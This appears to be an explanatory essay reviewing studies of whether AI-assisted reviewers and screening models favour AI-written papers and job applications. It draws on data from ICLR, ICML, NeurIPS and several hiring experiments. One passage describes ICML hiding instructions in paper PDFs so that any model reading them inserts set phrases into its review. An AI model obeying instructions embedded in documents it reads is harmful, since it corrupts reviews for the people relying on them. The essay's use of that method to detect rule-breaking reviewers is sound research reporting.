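Machine-learning conferences are the best place to compare how people and models judge the same work, because some of them publish their reviews and scores. Most conferences keep these private for rejected papers, but the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes them, so researchers rely heavily on its data.

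An ICLR paper usually goes to three or four reviewers. Each writes a report and scores the paper from 1 to 10, where 5 means slightly below the standard for acceptance and 6 slightly above. The authors reply, and reviewers can change their scores during the discussion. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a group of papers, then weighs the reviews, writes a summary called a meta-review and recommends acceptance or rejection. More senior chairs help make the final decisions. Reviewers don't learn the authors' names, but they may still see a disclosure of AI use or suspect it from the prose.

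People can use models at every stage of peer review. Authors write with them, reviewers use them to read papers and draft reports, and area chairs use them to summarise the reviews. At ICLR 2025, a model also gave reviewers feedback on their reviews. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback revised what they had written. The detection company Pangram Labs estimated that about 21% of ICLR's reviews a year later were entirely AI-generated, a figure cited in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026).

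Most AI use in peer review is unofficial. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) checked the reviewer rules at 63 leading AI conferences and found that 13 banned AI, 32 allowed some uses and 17 had no policy. Only AAAI ran its own system, which produced labelled AI reviews that appeared alongside the human ones. Medical journals were stricter, with 28 of 48 banning AI.

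### Do AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers?

If models prefer AI text, reviewers who rely on a model should rate AI-assisted papers more favorably. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for this effect in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from the large machine-learning conferences ICLR (2024 and 2025), NeurIPS (2024 and 2025) and ICML (2025).

Sharma and colleagues first used word frequencies to work out which texts involved AI. Their method starts with two word distributions, one from computer science abstracts written by people and one from AI paraphrases of those abstracts. It treats a new text as a mixture of the two and finds the AI share, α, that would make the observed words most likely. They classed a paper or review as AI-assisted if α was above 0.15, and as human otherwise.

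By this measure, 26.65% of reviews and 3.31% of papers at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted. The "human" papers must include many whose authors used AI lightly, since most ICLR authors disclosed some use a year later, usually for editing. Reviews are also hard to classify. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) tested a different detector, which flagged almost every fully generated review but only 39.5% of human reviews that AI had polished. The comparison is therefore between texts with a lot of recognisable AI wording and all other texts.

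These are the average ratings for the two years of ICLR:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human paper** | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| **AI-assisted paper** | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews rated both AI-assisted and human papers higher, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for the AI-assisted papers. This looks like favouritism, although AI-assisted reviews still rated the AI-assisted papers below the human ones.

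Papers in different fields might attract both more AI use and different scores, so Sharma and colleagues adjusted for subject area with a regression:

rating = 5.145 − 0.962 × (AI-assisted paper) + 0.253 × (AI-assisted review) + 0.376 × (both) + subject area

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. An AI-assisted review therefore adds 0.253 points to a human paper, and 0.253 + 0.376 = 0.629 points to an AI-assisted one. The 0.376 is the apparent extra kindness toward AI-assisted papers, and adjusting for subject hardly changed it.

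The regression still compares different papers with each other. AI-assisted papers with AI-assisted reviews may have been better than those with only human reviews, which would make the AI-assisted reviews look more lenient than they were. To address this, Sharma and colleagues took the 10,945 papers with both kinds of review and subtracted each paper's average human rating from its average AI-assisted rating. The gap was 0.340 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.244 for human papers. The extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers therefore fell to 0.096 points and was no longer statistically significant, even on a one-sided test (p = 0.058).

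They attribute the remaining difference to leniency towards weak papers in general. To check this using a measure of quality separate from the ratings they were comparing, they set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper and grouped the papers by that review's score. For papers that scored 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews did. The gap was close to zero for medium and good papers.

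By Sharma and colleagues' counts, 52% of AI-assisted papers (173 of 333) were in the weakest group, compared with about 28% of human papers (2,595 of 9,436). If an AI-assisted review adds 0.45 points to all papers in that group, whether or not AI helped write them, and nothing to the rest, AI-assisted papers will gain about 0.11 points more on average than human papers, which is enough to account for the whole 0.096.

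Within the quality groups, AI-assisted reviews showed no significant extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers. But only 29 AI-assisted papers were in the top group and about 65 in each of the middle two, so the analysis could have missed a modest preference. At one of the other conferences, NeurIPS 2025, AI-assisted reviews raised the ratings of AI-assisted papers by 0.177 points on a six-point scale but left those of human papers unchanged, a significant difference. The ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2024 data showed no significant difference, so the NeurIPS 2025 result may be due to chance.

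Human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers nearly a point lower than human ones. Sharma and colleagues used software to classify the papers after the reviews, so this gap is not a disclosure penalty. It was about one point among the weakest papers and close to zero among the best. Reviewers may have disliked the AI prose in weak papers, or the weak AI-assisted papers may have been worse than the weak human ones. The quality measure was a single set-aside review, which is a rough guide because two papers that each got a 3 from one reviewer can differ a great deal.

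### When a model reviews alone

In an AI-assisted review, a person chooses or at least submits the score. To see how a model would score papers alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers from the 2025 conferences. It gave almost all the ICLR papers a 6 or 7, regardless of how human reviewers rated them.

GPT-4o scored AI-assisted ICLR papers 2.248 points higher than people did, and human-written ones 1.623 points higher. The difference of 0.625 points was statistically significant and far larger than the 0.096 found for real AI-assisted reviews. But scores bunched as tightly as GPT-4o's would produce such a difference without any preference for AI text. Suppose a model gives every paper 6.5, while people give human-written papers 5.1 on average and AI-assisted papers 4.2. The model's scores will be 1.4 points higher than people's for the human-written papers and 2.3 points higher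 for the AI-assisted ones, although it treats both groups identically. Among accepted papers, where people rated the two groups about equally, GPT-4o's scores no longer showed the difference.

Other models have shown the same weakness. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found that GPT-5-mini inflated the ratings of papers people had rated low and came closer to people on the better ones. *Gen-Review* (2025), a large collection of generated ICLR reviews, also reports a strong lean towards positive ratings. Fichtl and colleagues had three models review 50 papers from ICLR 2026 in the version the human reviewers saw:

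| Reviewer | Average for accepted papers | Average for rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.18 | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 |
| Qwen3 | 7.95 | 7.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 |

GPT-5's scores were too high, but they ranked the papers in roughly the order people did, with a correlation of 0.62. The scores from Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout had almost no relation to which papers the conference accepted.

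Some newer models are no more lenient than people. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared human scores for 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 with scores from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The conference had accepted a third of the papers as oral presentations, its top category, and a third as posters, and had rejected the rest. GPT-5.4, Claude and the human reviewers all gave rejected papers a median score of 4 and accepted papers a median of 6. Gemini's medians were 6 and 8. The human scores clearly separated oral presentations from posters, but none of the three models' scores did. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored the best papers lower than people did.

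A model's comments may be useful even when its scores are not. Fichtl and colleagues split reviews of ICLR papers into separate criticisms. GPT-5's reviews covered 52% of the weaknesses that a paper's human reviewers had raised between them, while a single human review covered 27% of those raised by the other reviewers. But GPT-5 made a median of 36 points per review, compared with 11 for people, and its advantage largely disappeared when they adjusted for this. AAAI-26 authors and committee members surveyed by Biswas and colleagues preferred the conference's AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions.

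### Generated papers against human ones

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *LLM-REVal*, which simulated a conference. They took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and had a system built on two DeepSeek models write a competing paper from each one's keywords. The system searched the literature, proposed an idea, designed experiments and wrote the paper, but it predicted the experiments' results instead of running them. To stop it from winning by predicting huge improvements, the researchers capped each predicted improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper.

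A second system simulated the reviewing. One model played three reviewers, the authors replying to them and the area chair, and the paper passed if its average score was at least 6. The current version of the study uses three models from 2026 as judges:

| Judge | Average score, human / generated | Pairs won, human / generated | Papers accepted, human / generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 / 5.77 | 19% / 47% | 47% / 56% |
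| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 / 5.86 | 19% / 42% | 49% / 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 / 5.79 | 29% / 43% | 47% / 71% |

The remaining pairs were ties. The average advantage was only 0.14 to 0.33 points, but it changed many decisions because many papers were close to the threshold. Gemini favoured the generated papers by only 0.14 points and accepted 24 more of them.

Li, Gu and colleagues then asked 13 people with graduate-level training in computer science to judge 15 of the pairs, without telling them who or what had written the papers. Two people judged each pair. They preferred the human paper in 17 judgements (56.7%) and the generated one in 10 (33.3%), with 3 ties. A split this uneven could easily arise by chance.

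A bigger problem is that Li, Gu and colleagues picked the 15 pairs in which the model scores favoured the generated paper most. If the scores are partly noise, these pairs will include many of the models' worst mistakes, and people would be likely to disagree with those even if they agreed with the models on most of the other 85 pairs. The test therefore shows that people don't share the models' strongest preferences for generated papers, but not which papers people would prefer overall.

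The predicted results also limit what we can learn from the simulation about real conferences. A real experiment may fail or give an awkward result that the authors must explain, whereas the system could predict results that suited its argument, up to the cap. A paper with invented results would be worthless to science even if it were well written, but neither the models nor the human judges could tell from the text that nobody had run the experiments.

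A separate test avoids this problem by changing only the writing of human papers. Li, Gu and colleagues had a model rewrite papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the reported results. The papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after the model polished 40% of the text. The research stayed the same, so the increase comes mostly from the writing, although clearer writing can be a real improvement.

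Confident wording has a similar effect. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), six model reviewers scored confident and hesitant rewrites of the same 504 ICLR papers. Nearly every model scored the confident versions significantly higher, among both accepted and rejected papers. A model that prefers AI-written papers may partly be responding to their tone. Li, Gu and colleagues found that the abstracts of generated papers stayed positive even when they discussed risks and failures. Model reviewers scored human papers about the limitations of AI systems 0.3 to 0.5 points below papers proposing new methods, even though human reviewers had given both the same scores.

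### Why the two studies disagree

Sharma and colleagues asked whether AI-assisted reviews are more generous than human reviews, especially to AI-assisted papers. Li, Gu and colleagues asked whether a model scores generated papers above human ones. A judge could be unusually generous to AI-assisted papers and still score them below other papers, as the AI-assisted reviews at ICLR did, with an average of 4.78 for AI-assisted papers and 5.37 for the others.

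Leniency towards weak papers can't explain why generated papers outscored human ones in the simulation. If models only raised the scores of weak work, generated papers might match human ones but wouldn't beat them. Either the generated papers were better, at least judging by the text, or the models preferred something about the way they were written. The polishing test and the models' preference for AI-written abstracts in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues both support the second explanation.

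A preference of a few tenths of a point would fit both sets of results. In the simulation, the matched topics and capped results kept the papers fairly similar, so a small preference could decide which one won. At ICLR, human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers about a point lower than human ones, a gap that such a small preference would not have closed. *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform for human and AI researchers, reports something similar. Its AI reviewers gave AI-generated submissions lower average scores than human ones, both among papers that human experts accepted and among those they rejected.

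Reviewers may also have chosen the ICLR scores themselves, which would have kept the models' preferences out of them. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 73.8% of the ICML reviewers who used AI used it to polish their own writing. A reviewer who settles on a 4 before asking ChatGPT to tidy the report will still submit a 4. A detector may then flag the review as AI-assisted even though no model judged the paper.

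The models differed too. GPT-4o gave nearly every ICLR paper the same score, so any preference would be hard to detect. GPT-5.5 was better at telling papers apart, putting 80 on the right side of the threshold in a check on 50 accepted and 50 rejected ICLR papers. Repeating Sharma and colleagues' experiment with a current model would show whether the preference in the simulation also appears with real papers.

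### From scores to decisions

Sharma and colleagues found that human reviews agreed with the conference's decision 77.7% of the time and AI-assisted reviews 73.8%. They counted a review as agreeing if it scored an accepted paper above 5 or a rejected paper at 5 or below. Most of the disagreement in borderline cases came from leniency. Among papers whose set-aside review gave a 5, 91.6% of the AI-assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision had scored a rejected paper above 5.

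*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a wider gap at ICLR 2026. For 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, the average human score would rank a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI scores. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%.

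Neither comparison proves that human reviewers judge papers better than models do. Area chairs read the reviews before they decide, so a review may match the decision because the review was right or because it persuaded them.

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used a detector to estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted, and that nearly half of all submissions received at least one such review. The scores in these reviews were on average 0.14 points higher than those in human reviews of the same papers.

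To find out whether AI-assisted reviews affected acceptance, the researchers matched papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with similar papers that had none. If a paper had human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted score of 8, its match would also have human scores of 6 and 5, plus a third human score of any value. Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

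The matching can't rule out that reviewers who use AI are more generous to begin with. A busy reviewer might use ChatGPT and also give a 6 to avoid arguing with the authors, in which case banning AI would change the wording of the review but not the score. Latona and colleagues also didn't separate AI-written papers from human ones, so their estimate describes an advantage for any author who gets an AI-assisted review.

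The area chair, who writes the meta-review, has more influence than any single reviewer. Sharma and colleagues found signs of AI in up to 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews. Among papers with the same average score, spread of scores and subject area, those with AI-assisted meta-reviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%.

Although GPT-4o was too generous as a reviewer, it was too strict as an area chair. Given the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers, it recommended accepting 44, whereas the real chairs had accepted 107. So the chairs who used AI can't have been more lenient simply because they followed its recommendations. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chairs may use AI mainly to write up acceptances, which need less detailed argument than rejections, or that more lenient chairs may be more likely to use it.

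### ICML's two sets of rules

According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, ICML 2026 asked authors and reviewers which AI policy they would accept, then matched papers with compatible reviewers. Authors could require reviewers to work without AI or allow a more permissive policy, under which reviewers could use AI to understand a paper and polish their reports, but not to judge the work. Authors who required reviewers to work without AI had to be willing to review under the same rule.

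Sharma and colleagues objected to this matching before the results were known. They argued that because AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers, the matching could lead to more weak papers written with AI being accepted. Authors weren't asked whether they had used AI to write their papers, so the matching would have this effect only if authors who write with AI were also more willing to let reviewers use it, which seems likely.

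As an experiment, the conference organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed the permissive policy and randomly moved 1,686 of them to the ban. Kim and colleagues found that 27.0% of the moved papers were accepted, compared with 26.5% of the rest. On a six-point scale, the moved papers scored 3.31 on average and the rest scored 3.32. In a second comparison, the organisers randomly assigned reviewers to one policy or the other. Across 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

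One reason the effect was small is that many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using it in ways the policy prohibited. In a sample of reviews by people randomly assigned to a policy, detection software classified 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. The ban therefore reduced the share of reviews with detectable AI text by only about 13 percentage points compared with the permissive policy.

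With a change that small, the scores can't show whether AI-assisted reviews are lenient. If each AI-assisted review scored papers 0.25 points higher, as at ICLR, the permissive group's average would rise by about 0.03 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.07.

The acceptance rates are more informative. Among the randomised papers, 59% of reviews looked human-written under the ban and 37% under the permissive policy. Papers had nearly four reviews each, so those under the permissive policy averaged a little under one extra AI-assisted review. If the ICLR 2024 estimate of 3.1 points applied, their acceptance rate should have been two or three points higher than under the ban. It was half a point lower, give or take about two points.

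This casts some doubt on the earlier estimate, though the difference has several possible explanations. Reviewers may have used AI more for wording than for scoring, or the newer models may have been less lenient. Generous reviewers may also have been more likely to use AI in 2024, which would have made AI look responsible for their scores. ICML's *LLM Policy* also said the chairs would compensate for any systematic differences they found between the two groups, which could have narrowed a gap in acceptance.

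The organisers enforced the ban, but they caught only a fraction of the reviewers who broke it. They hid instructions in the PDFs for any model reading the paper to include two specific phrases in its review. This caught reviewers only if they uploaded the PDF and kept the model's wording. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers without review because 398 reviewers linked to them had broken the rules.

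The rules for area chairs were less clear in practice. ICML barred area chairs from using generative AI in any form, but Kim and colleagues say the chairs received no specific guidance. Of the 160 area chairs in the survey, 75 had used it. The experiment randomised only papers and reviewers, so an area chair who used AI could have decided a paper in either group.

Kim and colleagues compared reviewing policies rather than AI-written and human-written papers, so their results don't settle Sharma and colleagues' objection. Under the permissive policy, weak AI-written papers could have been accepted more often and other papers less often, leaving the overall acceptance rate unchanged. ICML could check by running an AI-text detector on the submissions and comparing the two randomised groups separately for papers with a lot of AI text and for those with little.

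## What happens in hiring, where a model screens first and a person decides?

At ICLR, a lenient AI-assisted review usually arrived with several human reviews, and an area chair could compare them. In hiring, a model that screens applications first can determine which ones reach the recruiter.

### Models choosing between two summaries of one applicant

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers wrote before language models were in wide use. They removed each applicant's opening self-description and had nine models each write a new one from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own version with the applicant's and chose the stronger candidate.

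The models saw only the two summaries at this stage, which gave the AI versions an advantage. One applicant's own summary asked for a customer service job and mentioned a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o had read the whole résumé, so its summary could add fluency in English and Twi, a university degree, and experience as a teacher and nursing aide. A judge could reasonably prefer GPT-4o's version.

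Xu and colleagues measured the preference as a gap, the rate at which a model chose its own summary minus the rate at which it chose the human one. Eight of the nine models favoured their own text, by between 26 and 98 percentage points. To control for content quality, the researchers used a regression that took account of each summary's length, vocabulary, tone and grammar, and of how closely it matched the rest of the résumé. The regression gives a number, β, for how strongly authorship still affects the choice, and the adjusted gap is:

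gap = e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305, which makes the odds about ten to one in favour of its own summary. It would choose its own about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. The published figure of 82% is the gap between these two rates, not the share of comparisons that the AI summary won. The adjusted gap was between 67 and 79 points for the five other models with strong preferences, and 28 points for the smaller Mistral-7B. The smallest model had no gap.

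The regression can only adjust for what the researchers measured, and a tone score doesn't measure whether a summary would help an employer. For a more direct check, nine people each compared 30 pairs of human and AI summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 consistently chose their own summaries, even where the nine people preferred the human version. But the people could open the full résumé and had to say which summary represented it better, so they had more information than the models and a different task.

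In another test, Xu and colleagues dealt with the added facts by having the models edit the applicant's own summary for clarity, with instructions not to add or remove any skills, jobs or claims. The left-hand column below gives the adjusted gaps for new summaries, and the right-hand column gives the gaps for edited ones, calculated with the same formula.

| Model | New summary | Edited summary |
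|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 49 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 63 |

The gaps shrank for every model but remained large. Even GPT-4o would choose the edited version about three times in four. Some of that preference is presumably justified, since the editing was meant to make the summaries clearer. These results are the closest to ordinary use, because many applicants ask a chatbot to improve what they have already written.

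Xu and colleagues call the effect self-preference, but the models had much weaker preferences between two AI-written summaries. After the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own new summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over Llama's by about 16. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama had almost no preference. An applicant may therefore gain more from using some AI model than from guessing which one the employer uses. The experiment can't confirm this, because no model chose between a human summary and one by a different model. Laurito and colleagues tested such pairings with product descriptions, and models still favoured the AI text on average.

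### From a preference to a shortlist

Xu and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how this preference might affect who gets an interview. Each run used five applicants from one occupation, with two summaries of each applicant, one written by a human and one by the judging model. The model received all ten summaries in random order, as if they described ten different people, and chose four finalists. The researchers did this 30 times for each of 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 as judges. A model with no preference for either kind of summary would choose two of each on average.

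The AI summaries did better in every occupation. Averaged across the three judges, they were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in business jobs such as sales and accounting and the smallest in fields such as agriculture. The 60% figure is ambiguous because Xu and colleagues also use "more likely" for differences between selection rates. If it is a ratio, about 2.5 of the four places went to AI summaries and 1.5 to human ones. If it is a difference in percentage points, the split was about 3.5 to 0.5.

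No employer took part, and nobody got or lost an interview. The simulation also made wording unusually important, because each applicant competed against a copy of themselves that differed only in the summary. Real applicants for an accounting job differ in qualifications and experience, so fewer outcomes should depend on the wording of one paragraph. Half the summaries in the simulated pool were written by humans and half by AI, and the advantage would be worth less to each applicant if nearly everyone used AI.

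Employers can reduce the preference, though this may make screening less accurate. Telling the models to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text cut the adjusted gap from 79 to 30 points for Llama, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek. Xu and colleagues also had each of these models vote alongside two very small ones, which reduced GPT-4o's gap to 30 points. However, two judges choosing at random would outvote GPT-4o a quarter of the time, and that alone would halve its gap to 41. One of the small models made choices that were almost unrelated to anything the researchers measured. Much of the improvement may therefore come from added randomness, which would also make the panel worse at recognising a good applicant.

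### Recruiters who don't know about the AI

*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, tested whether letters written with AI help also impress the people at the next stage. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen group got a ten-minute lesson in prompting ChatGPT and could use its free version, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers blocked ChatGPT for everyone else. Two recruiters from the chosen company then graded each letter without knowing about the two groups.

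Letters from the ChatGPT group scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The openings and closings improved most. The part about the applicant's motivation, which was most closely related to whether recruiters wanted to interview someone, did not clearly improve. ChatGPT cut language errors by nearly 40% but made the letters harder to read, mainly by using longer words. Weaker letters gained more than strong ones, which made good applicants harder to pick out.

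Abbas Nejad and colleagues found no significant effect on the recruiters' willingness to offer an interview, but with so few letters this is weak evidence of no effect. Their estimate is compatible with anything from a drop of about a quarter in the odds of a higher interview rating to more than a doubling of those odds. The recruiters were also rating students in an organised exercise, so even their interview ratings were stated intentions rather than actual offers.

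The researchers then had ChatGPT grade the same letters by the same criteria, without telling it which ones it had helped to write. This provides a rare comparison of a person and a model judging the same job applications:

| | Recruiters | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in overall grade from access to ChatGPT | 0.22 standard deviations | 0.29 standard deviations |
| Gain in grade for the motivation section | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.29 |
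| Letters written without ChatGPT that got a high interview rating | 28% | 88% |

The overall gains are too similar to show that the model favoured AI-assisted letters more than the recruiters did. The clearer difference is that the model graded more leniently. If an employer used it with a pass mark, it would let nearly everyone through and leave the decision to the recruiter. If the employer instead asked it for the ten best letters, its preference for AI-assisted text would influence which applicants reached the recruiter, while its leniency would have no effect.

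### Recruiters who do know

In their second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues recruited 401 human resources workers online, mostly in Britain, and gave each five letters to grade. The letters came from a set of twelve written in the first experiment, half of them by students with access to ChatGPT. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that some of the letters had been written with ChatGPT's help and had to guess which. A third knew which letters these were.

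Recruiters who had to guess which letters involved ChatGPT were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Those who knew didn't mark these letters down, unlike most readers of fiction in the disclosure experiments. But they rated the letters written without ChatGPT higher than the guessing group did, and were more willing to interview the writers. The researchers conclude that recruiters reward applicants who write without AI but don't penalise those who use it.

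That conclusion depends heavily on the comparison with the guessing group. Recruiters who knew rated the unassisted letters only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those who had heard nothing, a difference that could easily be chance. There was weak evidence that they were also more willing to offer an interview. Among the best letters, full knowledge changed the gap between assisted and unassisted ones by 0.04 standard deviations compared with hearing nothing. The guessing group was somewhat less willing to interview the writers of the best unassisted letters, so part of the apparent reward may come from removing suspicion. This top group had only four letters, two of each kind, so one unusual letter could change the result.

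The recruiters may have had little to learn from a disclosure, since they already believed, on average, that 61% of applicants use language models. The ordinary readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiment were much less suspicious, though they were judging a single letter rather than applicants in general.

A trial at the University of Michigan could separate the effect of the writing from the effect of what recruiters believe about it. Qiu and Wang (2024), in *The Impact of AI-assistance on Recruitment Judgment*, planned to advertise a research assistant job and have 250 evaluators rate six applicants each. AI would write some of the cover letters and people would write the others, and evaluators would sometimes be mistaken about which were which. Evaluators' rewards would depend on how well their rankings matched the applicants' performance on a real task, so the trial could also show whether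 preferring human letters helps employers find better workers. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, lists the trial as still in development and gives no results.

### What employers say and what they do

Surveys find a good deal of tolerance for AI in job applications, at least when the question is about using it to improve them. Zety's *66% of 500 HR managers approve of AI-enhanced resumes* gives its main result in its title, but Zety is a résumé and cover letter service with a commercial interest in the answer. In the second Dutch experiment, 49% of recruiters wanted to require applicants to disclose AI use, which is compatible with accepting some AI help.

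Recruiters who say they reject AI-written applications can reject only the ones they recognise. If they recognise them no better than the recruiters in the Dutch experiment did, they will reject human-written letters just as often. We can learn a recruiter's attitude from such a statement, but not which applicants lose out.

Results from actual hiring are different. CIPD, a professional body for human resources, describes an experiment on an online job market in which applicants who had algorithmic help with their résumés were hired 8% more often. The researchers found no sign that the help led employers to choose less qualified people. The experiment took place in 2021, before ChatGPT. Abbas Nejad and colleagues report that the software only suggested changes to what applicants had already written. The experiment therefore shows that employers reward cleaner writing, but provides little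 evidence about letters that a model wrote from scratch.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how hiring changed once applicants could generate a whole proposal with AI. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for small online jobs with a price and a short proposal, similar to a cover letter. The researchers analysed about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job, from 0 to 18, then estimated how much the score affected hiring after accounting for the worker's price, reputation, country and how quickly they found the job.

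Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by about $26. From late March 2024, the same advantage was worth about $15. The value per point fell more steeply, from about $9.20 to $3.30, because tailoring scores had become more spread out and one standard deviation covered more points.

Galdin and Silbert attribute the change to tailored proposals becoming less informative about workers. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. In April 2023, the platform introduced a tool that could generate a proposal at the click of a button. Among proposals from this tool, those that took the least time were the most tailored. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether the worker would do the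 job well.

Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so they had reason to discount every tailored proposal, including those that workers had written themselves. This kind of loss can occur without any disclosure. An honest statement that a proposal is human-written might not restore its value, because anyone can make the same claim.

The fall may have other causes. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, so employers may have read each one less carefully. Galdin and Silbert tried to limit this problem by estimating which applications employers had considered and analysing those separately. They also estimate, from an economic model rather than observed changes in hiring, that if written proposals revealed nothing, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

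If recruiters elsewhere also rely less on letters, whether they like or dislike AI writing will affect few decisions. But a screening model may still score the letters, in which case the employer would be using a document it no longer trusts to decide which applicants the recruiter meets.

### Does the recruiter stay independent?

The recruiter in the opening case received a letter that a model had already scored 84 out of 100. A person who sees that score no longer judges the letter independently, and may trust the score more than their own reading. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. How much this review protects applicants depends on how willing reviewers are to disagree with the software.

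Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people, who completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers matched the candidates' work histories for quality and used names and club memberships to signal race. In most tasks, participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured white candidates, non-white candidates, or neither.

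Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or balanced ones. When the model strongly favoured one group, they favoured that group up to 90% of the time. Their choices also stayed close to the recommendations when the bias was milder. Participants could still be influenced by recommendations they thought were poor. But taking a test of unconscious associations before the task could increase the selection of candidates who went against racial stereotypes by 13%.

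The candidates were about equally qualified, so participants gave up little by accepting the system's suggestions, and they had little time to find reasons not to. The experiment therefore shows that a recommendation can settle a close decision, but not that recruiters would pass over a clearly better applicant because of one.

Professional recruiters resisted a skewed model more in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a model has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates and a lower number means women were selected at a lower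 rate.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The model's top recommendations, where recruiters used the list | 0.710 |
| People recruiters contacted from that list | 0.791 |
| People they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |
| Everyone they contacted for these vacancies | 0.854 |
| Everyone contacted where recruiters skipped the list | 0.813 |

When recruiters chose from the model's list, they closed just over a quarter of its gap from equality. They came closer to equality when they went on to search the database themselves. The comparison between the last two rows is less reliable because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the type and difficulty of the job. Jobindex hid names, photos and gender, so recruiters couldn't simply add more women. They may have read the CVs more closely than the model did, or given weight to different things.

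Unlike Wilson and colleagues' participants, the recruiters at Jobindex did this work for a living, could see from candidates' replies how well they had done, and could look beyond the model's suggestions. But experience doesn't guarantee independent judgment. Kaya and Bogers describe research by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". If that is right, recruiters may check a screening model less as it improves, even if it still prefers AI-written text.

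The studies by Wilson and colleagues and by Kaya and Bogers concern race and gender, so applying them to AI authorship is an inference. Recruiters might be less likely to correct for a preference for AI text than for discrimination, because many know that hiring software can be biased against women or minorities, but few are likely to know that it may favour a chatbot's prose. But recruiters can read the prose themselves, and a ticked disclosure box gives them a specific reason to question a high score. The Dutch recruiters didn't mark letters down for disclosed AI use, but they saw no scores from a model.

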